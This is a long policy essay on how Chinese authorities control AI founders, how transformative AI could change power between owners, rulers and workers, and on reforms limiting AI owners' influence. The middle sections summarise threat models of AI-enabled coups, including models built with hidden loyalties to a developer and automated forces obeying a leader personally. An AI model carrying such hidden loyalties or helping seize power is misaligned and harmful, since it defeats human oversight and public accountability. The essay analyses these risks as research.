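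Party committees work through employees. Companies with three or more party members are supposed to form a cell, which may train staff, check compliance and try to influence managers. In *Private Enterprise under Xiconomics*, an opinion article for China Observers, von Carnap cites official figures of 1.6 million cells in private companies and estimates that nearly all technology firms have one. China has more than 50 million registered private companies, so a rate that high can only apply to larger ones. A cell may also do little in practice. The clearest sign that ByteDance takes its committee seriously came in 2018. After regulators closed one of the company's apps, its founder, Zhang Yiming, apologised publicly and promised to strengthen party work and hire thousands more censors.

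Chinese officials seldom publish their guidance on foreign chips. In September 2025 the Financial Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that the internet regulator had told ByteDance and Alibaba to stop buying a chip Nvidia had designed for China. Beijing later held back the H200 as well. A market researcher estimates that Chinese firms now supply 41 per cent of the domestic market for AI chips, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission*.

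Official guidance can slow a laboratory. The Financial Times reported that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train a model on Huawei's chips in 2025, and that DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's after technical failures. Alibaba is now training its next models on T-Head's chips, which suggests that domestic chips have become more usable since then.

In 2025 Chinese authorities advised leading AI founders and researchers to avoid the United States. By May 2026 some people at Alibaba and DeepSeek needed approval for any foreign trip, according to The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, which cites unnamed sources. Officials chose them for their importance to the country as well as their rank. On 15 September the government published rules that gave travel limits a firmer legal basis, allowing exit bans on people who might endanger industrial or technological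 security (The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026)).

Later that month Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed permission to travel abroad, even for short trips. 吳 (2026), in *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批*, notes speculation that the aim is to stop whole families from leaving. An executive whose spouse and children must stay behind has a strong reason to return.

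### DeepSeek and Liang Wenfeng

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, quickly gained official recognition. On 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released the reasoning model that made it famous, he attended a meeting of experts and businesspeople with Premier Li Qiang. Four weeks later, state television showed him and Jack Ma at a meeting with Xi Jinping. The central government had given DeepSeek little public attention before then, so officials probably embraced it because it had already succeeded.

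Liang held nearly 90 per cent of DeepSeek until its first funding round in June 2026, which raised more than $7.4 billion at a valuation above $50 billion. According to Mint's *DeepSeek becomes China’s most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise*, he kept control by requiring most outside investors to put their money into a limited partnership that he manages and to stay invested for five years. Outlook Business' *China’s AI Start-Up DeepSeek Closes $7.4 Bn Funding Round* reports that these investors have no votes.

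Liang also invested about $3 billion himself. If the $50 billion valuation included the new money and all the investors bought new shares, his original 90 per cent stake fell to about 77 per cent and his investment added 6 percentage points, leaving him with about 83 per cent. That stake would have been worth roughly $41 billion, twice the November value of an Anthropic co-founder's stake. Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*, reports that Liang repeatedly told investors he would keep pursuing artificial general intelligence. He could hardly have set such terms unless investors were eager, and the valuation under discussion in April had been only $10 billion (The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time*).

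The state got better terms than any other investor. China's national AI investment fund put about $150 million directly into DeepSeek, kept its voting rights and avoided the five-year restriction. Its stake is only about 0.3 per cent of the company, although it had earlier hoped to lead the round. These details come from unnamed sources, and Reuters could not confirm them, according to The Paypers' *DeepSeek raises USD 7 bln in debut funding round*. If they are correct, Liang had enough bargaining power to limit the fund's stake but not enough to hold it to the same terms as other investors. In October, powerful state-backed institutions joined a round of nearly $16 billion, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*.

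Liang's voting control does not protect him or his staff from limits on travel. In March 2025 The Information reported that some employees had handed in their passports. No public document shows whether Liang himself needs permission to leave. He holds a greater share of the votes in his company than Mark Zuckerberg does at Meta, but Zuckerberg's researchers do not face such limits on attending conferences abroad.

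### Manus and the sale to Meta

The founders of Manus tried to escape this kind of oversight by moving their company out of China. The company, Butterfly Effect, began there in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. In March 2025 it launched Manus, an AI agent that can browse the web and write reports with little supervision. That summer it moved to Singapore and laid off staff in China, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). Chinese founders had used such moves, known as "Singapore-washing", to avoid restrictions from both Beijing and Washington.

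In late December, Meta bought the AI startup Manus for more than $2 billion, about four times its previous valuation. Chinese authorities began investigating almost immediately. On 27 April 2026, the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, ordered the companies to undo the sale. *Meta Thought It Had a $2 Billion Deal for AI Startup Manus* (Small, 2026) reports that the investigation concerned export controls and technology transfer. According to the Financial Times, the authorities had also barred two co-founders from leaving China.

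Meta obeyed the order, although it said that the deal "complied fully with applicable law", according to *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026). The commission had published only a brief statement, so outsiders can't tell how well its reasons fitted the law. China's foreign investment law makes security review decisions final, so the companies would have no appeal if the commission acted under that law. Meta may have complied partly because advertisers based in China paid it about $18 billion in 2024.

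By June, Meta had cut Manus off from its data systems, and the founders were seeking $1 billion to buy the company back (Stan, 2026, *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*). Manus announced the separation on 11 August and told some users that it would delete everything they had created since the sale. Its three founders were back in charge by September. Ownership was still unsettled, and Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies, was in talks to become the biggest shareholder, according to China Money Network's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Deal* (2026).

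Manus had already moved its registration, its product and part of its staff. The founders kept the product but lost the sale, because Beijing could still reach two of them in person and had influence over the buyer. Rithmire's account implies that owners who distrust the state are likely to try to move wealth abroad in this way. It also helps explain why the state then made leaving harder. Rules that took effect on 1 June let officials review overseas transfers of technology and staff, including sending experts abroad to train others (China Money Network's *China Strengthens Oversight on Overseas Investments in Key Tech Sectors* (2026)).

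### Zhipu, MiniMax and Moonshot

Zhipu has been closer to the state from the start. Researchers from Tsinghua University founded it in 2019, and several city governments have helped finance it. In March 2025 alone, state-backed investors from Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu invested about 1.8 billion yuan. Two months earlier, the American government had restricted exports to Zhipu, accusing it of helping to modernise China's military. State investors were therefore replacing foreign partners that Zhipu was unlikely to keep.

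When Zhipu listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, all its shares carried equal votes. MiniMax, which listed a day later, gave its founder, Yan Junjie, shares with extra votes. Hong Kong limits such shares to ten votes each, and the extra votes lapse if the holder dies or leaves the board. These limits are stricter than SpaceX's arrangement. MiniMax relied more than Zhipu on private investors such as Alibaba and Tencent and earned most of its revenue abroad, but it too needed Chinese approval to offer its chatbots at home.

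In April 2026, regulators reportedly told StepFun and Moonshot, the then-unlisted maker of the Kimi models, to refuse American money unless the government approved (AsiaOne's *China to curb US investment in tech companies, Bloomberg News reports*). This gives founders fewer investors to choose from and so strengthens the bargaining power of domestic investors, including state funds. In September, the internet regulator was reportedly also checking whether Moonshot and DeepSeek had passed users' requests to Anthropic's Claude (InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026)).

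### What founders gain from the arrangement

Founders who obey the party-state can become extremely rich. Liang's stake is the largest example, and MiniMax's shares doubled on their first day of trading. Chinese laboratories also face little direct competition from ChatGPT or Claude, though this is partly because OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services in China.

Public procurement benefits some founders more than others. Local governments began using DeepSeek's models within weeks of its success in 2025, and Shenzhen's Futian district introduced 70 "AI employees" based on them. Because the models are open-weight, this adoption brought DeepSeek more prestige than revenue. Zhipu gains more because it charges state companies and public bodies, among other customers, to install models on their own computers.

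Private businesses gained more formal legal protection in May 2025, when a law to promote the private economy took effect. The law forbids officials from imposing unlawful fines and charges on businesses, but it does not let a founder challenge the party, and it did not prevent the intervention against Manus a year later.

### Whether Chinese owners also influence the state

The history of the 2023 AI rules casts doubt on the idea that the Chinese state disciplines companies without being captured by them, though these cases could suggest it. The April draft would have made providers guarantee that their training data was true and accurate. Companies and academics objected that this was impossible, and the July version required only effective measures to improve the data. It also exempted models that companies do not offer to the public. Regulators may have relaxed the rules for the sake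 of growth, but that too would be a sign of the companies' structural power.

Some lobbying is open. Liu Qingfeng, chairman of the AI company iFlytek, is a deputy to China's legislature, the National People's Congress. He has used the position to call for more support for AI built on domestic chips, which iFlytek uses to train its models. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had complained about the electricity costs of less efficient Chinese chips. Several provinces then cut power bills by up to half for data centres that used these chips. The companies accepted the central government's aim of using domestic chips and got local governments to pay part of the cost.

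Competition among local governments makes such bargains easier. A city that wants an AI industry can offer cheap electricity, offices or investment, and a founder can use one city's offer to get a better one from another, as American companies do with states. But the central government, not the cities, controls exit bans and chip imports.

Falling share prices can restrain even central regulators. In December 2023 the video game regulator proposed limits on players' spending, and Tencent and its competitor NetEase lost about $80 billion of market value in a day. The draft disappeared from the regulator's website the following month, and Reuters reported that the government had removed the official responsible. In *High Wire* (2024), the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang attributes similar swings between lenient and harsh regulation partly to a hierarchy in which agencies overreact once the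 top leaders show concern.

Owners have had less success in avoiding tax and security rules for reasons other than their industry's contribution to growth. Chinese property taxes are a partial exception. The central government has announced pilot schemes for years, but developers and the local officials who depend on land sales have helped to prevent a general tax on homes. Such a tax would also have required officials to reveal what they own. This resistance is closer to Winters's wealth defence, and to mutual endangerment, than anything AI founders are known to have achieved.

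The export controls that Beijing proposed in October 2026 leave companies room to earn money abroad. They cover 23 AI-related technologies, including large language models, but not foreigners' use of Chinese models through websites and apps, according to a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster and cited in *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). The account also said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release their models openly and license them overseas. Founders can therefore sell abroad with Beijing's permission, but nothing in the proposal would allow them to move their companies out of China, as Manus did.

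## What changes if AI replaces workers, officials and soldiers

China limits its AI researchers' travel because its laboratories can't easily replace them. Most research on oligarchs similarly assumes that owners and rulers need many people to work for them, run their offices and fight. Winters's civil oligarchs can live unarmed because police officers and judges enforce their property rights. Suharto's tycoons needed his protection, but he needed soldiers and ministers. He resigned in May 1998 after 14 ministers refused to serve in a new cabinet.

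Transformative AI, meaning AI able to do most economically valuable work, would undermine this assumption. Owners might gain their own means of coercion and administration, rulers might become able to monitor and seize wealth without any elite's help, or owners and rulers might become a single group. No country has had such AI, so the arguments for each outcome rest on assumptions and comparisons with older cases.

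### What people can refuse to do

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments serve their citizens partly because people vote and partly because states can't function without workers, taxpayers and soldiers. South Korea and Taiwan, for example, educated their people while still autocracies and became democracies about two generations later. Officials and soldiers can also disobey. In August 1991 a group of Soviet leaders tried to take power in Moscow, but a KGB special unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed.

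Owners depend on their employees too. OpenAI's board had to take Sam Altman back in 2023 because nearly all the staff threatened to leave. If AI had been doing the research, the board could have let them leave. Founders with voting control would be even more secure in an automated company, since employee protests are one of the few things that still limit them.

Automation would also change how easily a government could take a company. In the invented example of a $1,000 billion company, the owners lost $545 billion by moving abroad, and staff accounted for $250 billion of the company's value. If AI takes over the staff's work and their value passes to the model weights, which are easy to copy, the loss from leaving falls to $470 billion. If their value passes to the chips, which are hard to move, the loss rises to $670 billion. Rivals can often match a model within months, so chips may well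 be the scarcer asset, which would make it harder for owners to leave. A ruler would also have more reason to seize an automated laboratory, because it could keep improving its models after the researchers left.

All three outcomes above assume that someone still controls the AI. Kulveit and colleagues think that people could lose influence without anyone planning to take it. Companies and states that let AI make more decisions would outcompete those that insisted on human review. This could eventually weaken the owners as well, because a founder who checked every important decision would be slower than competitors who didn't.

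### Owners with their own means of force

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe how a small group could use AI to seize a government. A head of government could have military systems built to obey him instead of the law. A developer could build hidden loyalties into models that armies and ministries later use. A few people with sole access to the best models could plan, hack and design weapons much better than anyone trying to stop them.

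The most plausible way for an AI owner to seize power is to give AI systems hidden loyalties. The owner would not need to build an army. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* points out that a few battalions have sometimes carried out a coup by persuading other forces to stay out of it. The Pentagon raised a related fear in its dispute with Anthropic, claiming that a future version of Claude might contain hidden changes.

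*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) adds that a leading company might build an automated force from scratch. This would require a large technological lead, and the paper explains how a small one could grow. Suppose that growth keeps accelerating, so that an economy's size after t periods is e^(t²), and that the leader is one period ahead. The leader's economy is then e^(2t + 1) times as large as its follower's, or about 20 times after one period and 150 times after two. If both grew at the same constant rate, the ratio would not change.

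The example assumes that followers can't copy the leader, which doesn't fit the AI industry so far. A company planning a coup would also have to get past its customers' tests and keep its remaining staff quiet. Laboratories own no weapons, and a government can cut off the electricity to their data centres. For now, these obstacles make an owner's coup the least likely of the three outcomes.

The owner of an AI company could coerce a government without overthrowing it. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) suggests that American AI companies could one day in effect go on strike against another country by withdrawing the systems that do its work. This threat would be much stronger than today's threats to invest elsewhere, because the damage would begin at once.

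If several owners acquired their own forces, the result would resemble what Winters calls a warring oligarchy. The important difference is that machines that obeyed their owner could not desert him for a richer rival, as a chief's fighters could.

### Rulers who no longer need the owners

Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues argue in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003) that leaders stay in office by rewarding the supporters they can't do without. MacAskill and Moorhouse think automated armies, police and bureaucracies would let a dictator rule with far fewer of them.

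In Guriev and Sonin's model, the main limit on a strong ruler is that he needs the support of one of the two company owners. If his security forces were automated and loyal, he could rob both. He would still have to leave them enough to keep them producing, unless AI could run their companies.

The best evidence that AI helps rulers control people comes from China. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja and colleagues found that local governments bought more facial-recognition technology after political unrest, and that these purchases reduced later protests. The suppliers went on to develop more software, including commercial products, which shows that companies can profit from helping a government keep control. The police still had to act on what the cameras recorded, so AI made human forces more effective without replacing them.

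AI could make wealth easier to monitor too. An AI system might need only hours to untangle partnerships that American tax inspectors now cannot. An honest tax agency could use such a system as well as a dictator could. But the system would not have saved the tax cases that the head of the IRS quashed in the 1970s. Owners could also use AI to invent more complicated structures.

Rulers can become independent of owners only if they have systems that obey them personally, if suppliers are willing or unnecessary, and if courts and legislatures fail to stop them. The Pentagon's demand that AI companies accept "any lawful use" does not go this far, because it still limits use to what is lawful. But much depends on who decides what is lawful. A human soldier can refuse an order he considers illegal, while an automated one will refuse only if someone has designed it to.

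### Mergers and nationalisation

Carvalho explores a worst case in which the government and the leading companies grow together into an "AI complex". To keep ahead of China, the government exempts AI companies from rules on land, energy and copyright. It then finances the strongest companies, limits competition and guards their models against theft. With cheap capital and lighter regulation, these companies buy up their suppliers and customers. Revenue from wage taxes falls as people lose their jobs, so the government has to agree on new taxes with the AI companies, which gain a say in how it spends the money.

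Formal votes may be a poor guide to who controls such a partnership. In a fictional scenario by 80,000 Hours, a company holds only three of the nine seats on a national AI council, but its systems provide the council's security, data analysis and advice. The other members come to get their view of the world largely from the company's models.

A government could instead take over the companies. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the American government would be running some kind of project to build superhuman AI, because it would not leave such a powerful technology to start-ups. At the end of 2026 the government was still relying on a voluntary accord.

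Full nationalisation would be expensive because the Constitution requires the government to pay owners for property it takes. Anthropic alone, at $1.1 trillion, would cost nearly a sixth of what the federal government spends in a year. The founders would lose their company but could still spend the proceeds on politics. The president also can't easily act alone, because in 1952 the Supreme Court stopped Harry Truman from seizing steel mills without authority from Congress.

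Temporary control is more realistic. The US government took over the railways in late 1917, paid the owners for their use and returned them in 1920. But even temporary control of an AI company could be dangerous if a president used its models to make his power permanent. As 80,000 Hours warns, government oversight that prevents a company from seizing power can make it easier for officials to seize it.

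### The comparison with oil states

Income and payroll taxes supply more than four-fifths of American federal revenue, and most of that comes from wages. If AI companies funded the government instead, the government would gain less from a healthy and educated population and lose less by ignoring it. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to a rentier state, which gets its revenue from oil or other rents and needs its citizens less. They use the comparison as an illustration and don't test it.

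Political scientists disagree about whether oil harms democracy. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross studied 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports were less democratic. He suggested that oil money lets governments keep taxes low, buy support and pay for security forces. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo compared countries with their own past, in some cases back to 1800, and found no general tendency for oil to make them more authoritarian.

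Jørgen Andersen and Ross then re-examined Haber and Menaldo's data in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) and found that oil did hinder democracy, but only from about 1980, after many governments had taken over their oil industries from foreign companies. Thad Dunning argued in *Crude Democracy* (2008) that oil can even help democracy in very unequal countries, because the rich have less to fear from voters when oil pays for public spending.

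The evidence that oil helps dictators stay in power is stronger than the evidence that it destroys established democracies. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and remained one. This should somewhat reassure Americans, though no rich democracy has ever stopped needing most of its workers.

Who owns the industry also seems to matter. In *Oil Is Not a Curse* (2010), Pauline Jones Luong and Erika Weinthal studied the former Soviet countries and found that private domestic ownership of oil led to better tax systems, because governments and owners had to negotiate the rules. A government that taxes private AI companies would likewise have to bargain with their owners, even if it could ignore its citizens. Nationalisation would remove the need to bargain, so it could make a country more like the oil states that worry Ross.

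Most countries have no frontier AI companies to tax, so AI may reduce their tax revenue, making them more like oil importers than oil states. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) examines a country whose AI comes from a foreign company that charges licence fees and records its profits abroad. In the long run the country's corporate tax collects almost nothing from those profits. In the main scenario of *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026), automating more public services would strain budgets in all but two European Union countries, because they would lose more in taxes than they saved. The model assumes full employment, so the strain could be worse if people lost their jobs.

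Losing political influence doesn't always make people poor. Gulf monarchies spend heavily on their citizens while giving them little say in government. *Position* (2026), a paper proposing a tax on AI use, is wrong to claim that most Saudis and Omanis live in abject poverty. People in an automated economy might also live comfortably, but they would depend on the continued generosity of whoever controlled it.

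### Why the change may be smaller or slower

Competition among AI companies makes a coup by one company's owner much harder, because a government can use another company's model to check that owner's. It protects less against a ruler, who needs only one willing supplier. Competition among states should stop any one of them from dominating the world, but it also gives each a reason to automate its army before its rivals do.

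Open-weight models would reduce owners' power to threaten customers, as Carvalho acknowledges, because anyone could run a substitute. But cheap AI that anyone can use would still replace workers, so it wouldn't restore their bargaining power. Governments and companies with the most chips could also run many more copies of the same model than everyone else.

Voting may be people's best protection. Pensioners seldom work or fight, and they pay less tax on wages than younger people, yet politicians avoid cutting their pensions because they vote. Alaskans have also defended their dividend from the state's oil fund. In 1999 about 83 per cent of voters opposed letting the government spend some of the fund's earnings. So people can protect their income by voting even when the economy doesn't need them. But both groups live in a country that still needs human workers and soldiers, who would be hard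 to govern if a leader cancelled elections.

Adoption may also take decades. In a 2023 survey cited by 80,000 Hours, AI researchers gave a 50 per cent chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but the same chance of automating every occupation only by 2116. The difference shows how much the answers depend on the wording. If AI replaces office workers long before soldiers, governments will lose tax revenue while they still depend on human soldiers. Unemployed voters would then have time to demand a share of the profits.

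The following observations would help to show which way a country was heading.

| Outcome | Observations in favour | Observations against |
|---|---|---|
| Owners gain their own means of force | One company stays years ahead; inspectors find hidden loyalties in models that governments use; AI companies acquire armed drones | Auditors can reliably detect hidden loyalties; armies keep people in command and use several suppliers |
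| Rulers no longer need owners | Security systems obey a leader personally; seized laboratories keep improving without their founders | Automated forces refuse unlawful orders; courts can inspect them and order changes |
| Owners and rulers merge | The government exempts a few companies from competition law, relies on them for most of its revenue and gives their executives official powers | Agencies buy through open competition; regulators stay independent; companies can still sue the government and win |

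Since 2025, Trump's intervention at Nvidia and the federal stake in Intel have been small steps towards a merger of companies and government in the United States, but Anthropic's partial victory in court suggests that the two remain separate. The share of income that goes to workers is a more basic indicator for all three outcomes. Kulveit and colleagues estimate that it has stayed at around 60 per cent in the United States for more than a century. A large, lasting fall would suggest that owners were starting to need workers less, though it would not show whether governments could do without soldiers.

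## Proposals to limit the political power of AI owners

Voters can make governments tax and regulate AI owners as long as those governments still depend on human workers and soldiers. Reforms could slow the growth of fortunes, loosen owners' control of companies, make it harder to turn money into influence, or stop officials from favouring particular owners. Many of the proposals would give the state more power, which a leader might use for himself.

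| Step it interrupts | Proposal | Main terms | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accumulation | French minimum tax | At least 2 per cent of wealth a year from people with over €100 million | The National Assembly rejected it in October 2025 |
| Accumulation | Windfall clause | Up to 50 per cent of extremely large profits | No leading AI company has publicly signed it |
| Accumulation | OpenAI's public fund | 5 per cent of each leading AI company | Preliminary talks in July 2026 |
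| Accumulation and control | American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act | Half the shares of large AI companies | Introduced in the Senate in June 2026 |
| Control | Expiry of extra votes | Seven years after listing, unless shareholders renew them | American exchanges have not adopted it |
| Influence | Maine's limit on super PAC donations | $5,000 a year per donor | A federal judge blocked it in July 2025 |
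| Influence | Ukraine's law on oligarchs | Restrictions on people who meet three of four criteria | Passed in 2021; the government postponed the register |
| Selective favour | AI OVERWATCH Act | Congressional review of chip exports to rival countries | A House committee approved it in January 2026 |

### Taxes on wealth and on loans

The economist Gabriel Zucman designed the French proposal as a minimum tax of 2 per cent of a person's wealth. Someone with €1 billion who already paid €5 million in other taxes would owe another €15 million.

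A tax at that rate would slow a fortune's growth but not stop it. A $20 billion stake that earns 7 per cent a year grows to about $77 billion in 20 years without the tax and about $52 billion with it. With an 8 per cent tax, the owner would still have nearly $15 billion. Sergey Brin's campaign against California's billionaire tax cost $102 million, so a wealth tax would have to take nearly all of a fortune before its owner ran short of money for politics.

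European experience with wealth taxes is discouraging, though less so than opponents suggest. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, counted 12 members with a general wealth tax in 1990 and only four in 2017. Governments often exempted so many assets that the taxes raised little. In *Behavioral Responses to Wealth Taxes* (2022), Marius Brülhart and colleagues found that when a Swiss canton cut its rate by one percentage point, the wealth that residents reported rose by at least 43 per cent over six years. Only about a quarter of that increase came from people moving. Some of the rest may have come from more honest reporting, but AI founders would find it harder to under-report their listed shares because the ownership of those shares is public.

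Owners can get money to spend without selling their shares by borrowing against them. *No More Tax-Free Lunch for Billionaires* (2024), by Edward Fox and Zachary Liscow, proposes taxing very rich people when they borrow against shares that have risen in value. If the Anthropic co-founder in the earlier example had paid almost nothing for the shares and borrowed $1 billion, a 37 per cent tax would take about $370 million. But Fox and Liscow found that the richest Americans borrow much less than their untaxed gains, so the tax would not reach most of a fortune.

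A leader could misuse either tax by ordering audits of his opponents. Since 1998, federal law has barred the president and his staff from asking the IRS to start or stop an audit of a particular taxpayer. Officials also have little discretion in valuing listed shares, though they would have more in valuing shares of a private company such as OpenAI.

### The windfall clause

*The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, suggests that AI companies promise in advance to give away part of any enormous profits. Its illustrative schedule works like income tax brackets. A company would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1 per cent of world output, 1 per cent on profits between 0.1 and 1 per cent of world output, 20 per cent on profits between 1 and 10 per cent, and 50 per cent on anything above that. If world output is $120 trillion, a company that earned $300 billion would owe $1.8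 billion, and one that earned $2 trillion would owe about $171 billion.

Companies might sign such a contract now because none of them knows whether it will ever have to pay. A court could enforce the contract without involving the president. But by the time a large payment came due, the owners would have the money and influence to renegotiate. OpenAI has already abandoned a similar promise. From 2019 it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and reserved the excess for its nonprofit, but in its 2025 restructuring it replaced the capped returns with ordinary shares.

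### A national fund that owns AI shares

U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, would give the public an immediate share of large AI companies. It covers companies with more than $200 million a year in receipts from advanced models, AI data centres, chips or robots. Each company would double the number of its shares in every class and give the new ones to a national fund.

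Every existing owner's percentage would therefore halve. An Anthropic co-founder's $20 billion stake would fall to about $10 billion, and Elon Musk's share of the votes in SpaceX's AI business would drop from 82.4 to 41.2 per cent. The fund would have exactly half the votes, so it could block any decision that needed a majority but would need another shareholder's support to pass one.

Sanders's office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that a 5 per cent annual payout could give everyone in America more than $1,000. The fund could not sell its shares, so the money would have to come from dividends. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that Sanders acknowledged many AI firms are not yet profitable. At a valuation of $1.1 trillion, Anthropic would have to pay about $55 billion a year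 in dividends to support that payout, half to the fund and half to its other shareholders. That is about two-thirds of its yearly sales at the October rate.

Alaska's oil fund shows that a public fund can last. Alaskans created it by constitutional amendment in 1976, as Universal Asset Owners' *The State Buys In* recounts. The constitution protects the money in the fund, but the state's Supreme Court ruled in 2017 that legislators can decide each year how much to pay out. The dividend fell from $3,284 a person in 2022 to $1,000 in 2025, according to the bill's figures.

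Hill and Menke, in *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita*, prefer a permanent fund like Norway's, which has $2.2 trillion. Norway's fund invests abroad and may hold at most 10 per cent of the votes in most companies, so it can't direct companies as Sanders intends. Small stakes can still influence the government that owns them. In November 2025 Norway's parliament suspended the fund's ethical exclusions after the finance minister warned that they might force the fund to sell its shares in Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet.

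Sam Altman's plan would create the same difficulty in the United States. Each leading AI company would give 5 per cent of its shares to a fund modelled on Alaska's. OpenAI's 5 per cent was worth about $42.6 billion at its March valuation (Tom's Hardware, *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*). Altman had been privately suggesting a government stake to officials well before Sanders announced his bill (Fortune, 2026). The plan might need an act of Congress, and Quartz (2026) found it unclear whether other companies would agree.

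A government that owned part of OpenAI would have a financial interest in decisions about limiting the release of the company's models, as Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) points out. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic may want insurance against regulation. That suspicion fits OpenAI better, because Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* mentions sovereign wealth funds only as a possible response to unprecedented unemployment.

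### Who would vote the public's shares

Under Sanders's bill, a seven-member commission would vote the shares to promote goals such as worker welfare and public safety. The president would choose the members from lists supplied by congressional leaders, with no more than four from one party. The president could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

Eleven days after Sanders introduced the bill, the Supreme Court struck down the same protection for members of the Federal Trade Commission. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that Congress probably can't protect commissioners who wield executive power. Sanders could argue that voting shares is different from issuing regulations. If the courts disagreed, a president could replace the commissioners and control half the votes in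 every large American AI company, which is much more power than Trump needed to get Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia.

Congress could still require a quorum or a supermajority, as the Congressional Research Service suggests. If five of the seven commissioners had to agree, the president's party could not act alone. But a president can disable a commission that needs a quorum by leaving seats empty. The Federal Election Commission needs four members to enforce the law, and it lost its quorum in 2025 after Trump dismissed one commissioner and others left.

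The government already owns stakes in 41 companies without any such commission, according to a Cato Institute count in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. The largest stake is in Intel. Congress did not approve the investments. When TIME asked Trump about stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, he said "I might", according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*.

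Giving the shares to citizens individually would spread the wealth without giving officials the voting rights. Axios mentions placing them in Trump accounts, the investment accounts for children that Congress created in 2025. Japan did something similar after the Second World War, but only under American occupation. The occupation authorities took shares from the families that controlled the largest business groups and put many of them on public sale, as Washington Monthly recounts. The families lost control of the groups.

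### Expiry dates for founders' votes

Shareholders can reduce a founder's control without giving the state any shares. In 2018 the Council of Institutional Investors asked the main American exchanges to require newly listed companies with dual-class shares, which carry unequal voting rights, to equalize those rights within seven years unless each class of shareholders voted to keep them unequal. The seven-year limit is roughly consistent with the finding that dual-class companies lose their valuation advantage after six to nine years.

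If every share carried equal votes, Mark Zuckerberg would fall from 61 to about 13 per cent of Meta's votes, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin from 52.7 to about 6 per cent of Alphabet's. Musk would still have about 46 per cent of SpaceX's votes, counting shares he has not yet earned, and that would usually be enough to win a vote. A rule for newly listed companies would now exclude all three companies and Anthropic. To cover them, Congress would have to apply the rule to existing companies, and their founders would probably sue.

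Ending special voting rights on a fixed date would be hard for a political leader to misuse, because he would have nothing to grant or refuse. It would also make private bargains harder, since founders could no longer promise a company's cooperation on their own. But a rule that ended every special voting right would also abolish Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and ordinary investors might care less about safety than its trustees do.

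### Limits on election money

In 2024, about three-quarters of Maine's voters approved a $5,000 annual limit on each donor's gifts to a super PAC. Under a similar limit on federal elections, the four main donors to the super PAC Leading the Future could together have given it $20,000 a year instead of $75 million. A federal judge blocked Maine's law because federal courts have since 2010 treated such limits as a violation of free speech.

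In May 2026, Sanders and Representative Summer Lee presented a bill to abolish super PACs, according to projuktizonebd's *Bernie Sanders proposes bill to give the public a 50% stake* (2026). The bill would face the same constitutional problem. Even if the courts reversed their rulings on donations, Musk could still buy advertisements himself, because the Supreme Court has protected individuals' own election spending since 1976.

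Disclosure rules are easier to defend in court. The DISCLOSE Act, which Democrats have introduced repeatedly, would make groups that spend on elections name donors who give $10,000 or more. This could reveal who provided the half of Public First Action's money that did not come from Anthropic. But a president could also use the disclosures to identify who funded his opponents' campaigns. Companies that supported Democrats were less likely to get tariff exemptions in Trump's first term, so donors have some reason to worry. The Senate split 49 to 49 on the bill in 2022, leaving it 11 votes short of the 60 it needed.

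### Ukraine's register of oligarchs

Ukraine tried to restrict oligarchs with a 2021 law that lets the state register anyone who meets three of four criteria: taking part in politics, having significant influence over the media, controlling a monopoly, and owning assets worth more than a million times the official subsistence minimum, then roughly $85 million. A registered oligarch may not finance parties or bid in large privatisations, and officials must report their contacts with him.

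The law had some effect before Ukraine registered anyone. Rinat Akhmetov, then the country's richest man, gave up his television and print businesses in July 2022 and cited the law as the reason. The war had badly damaged those businesses, so he may have had other motives.

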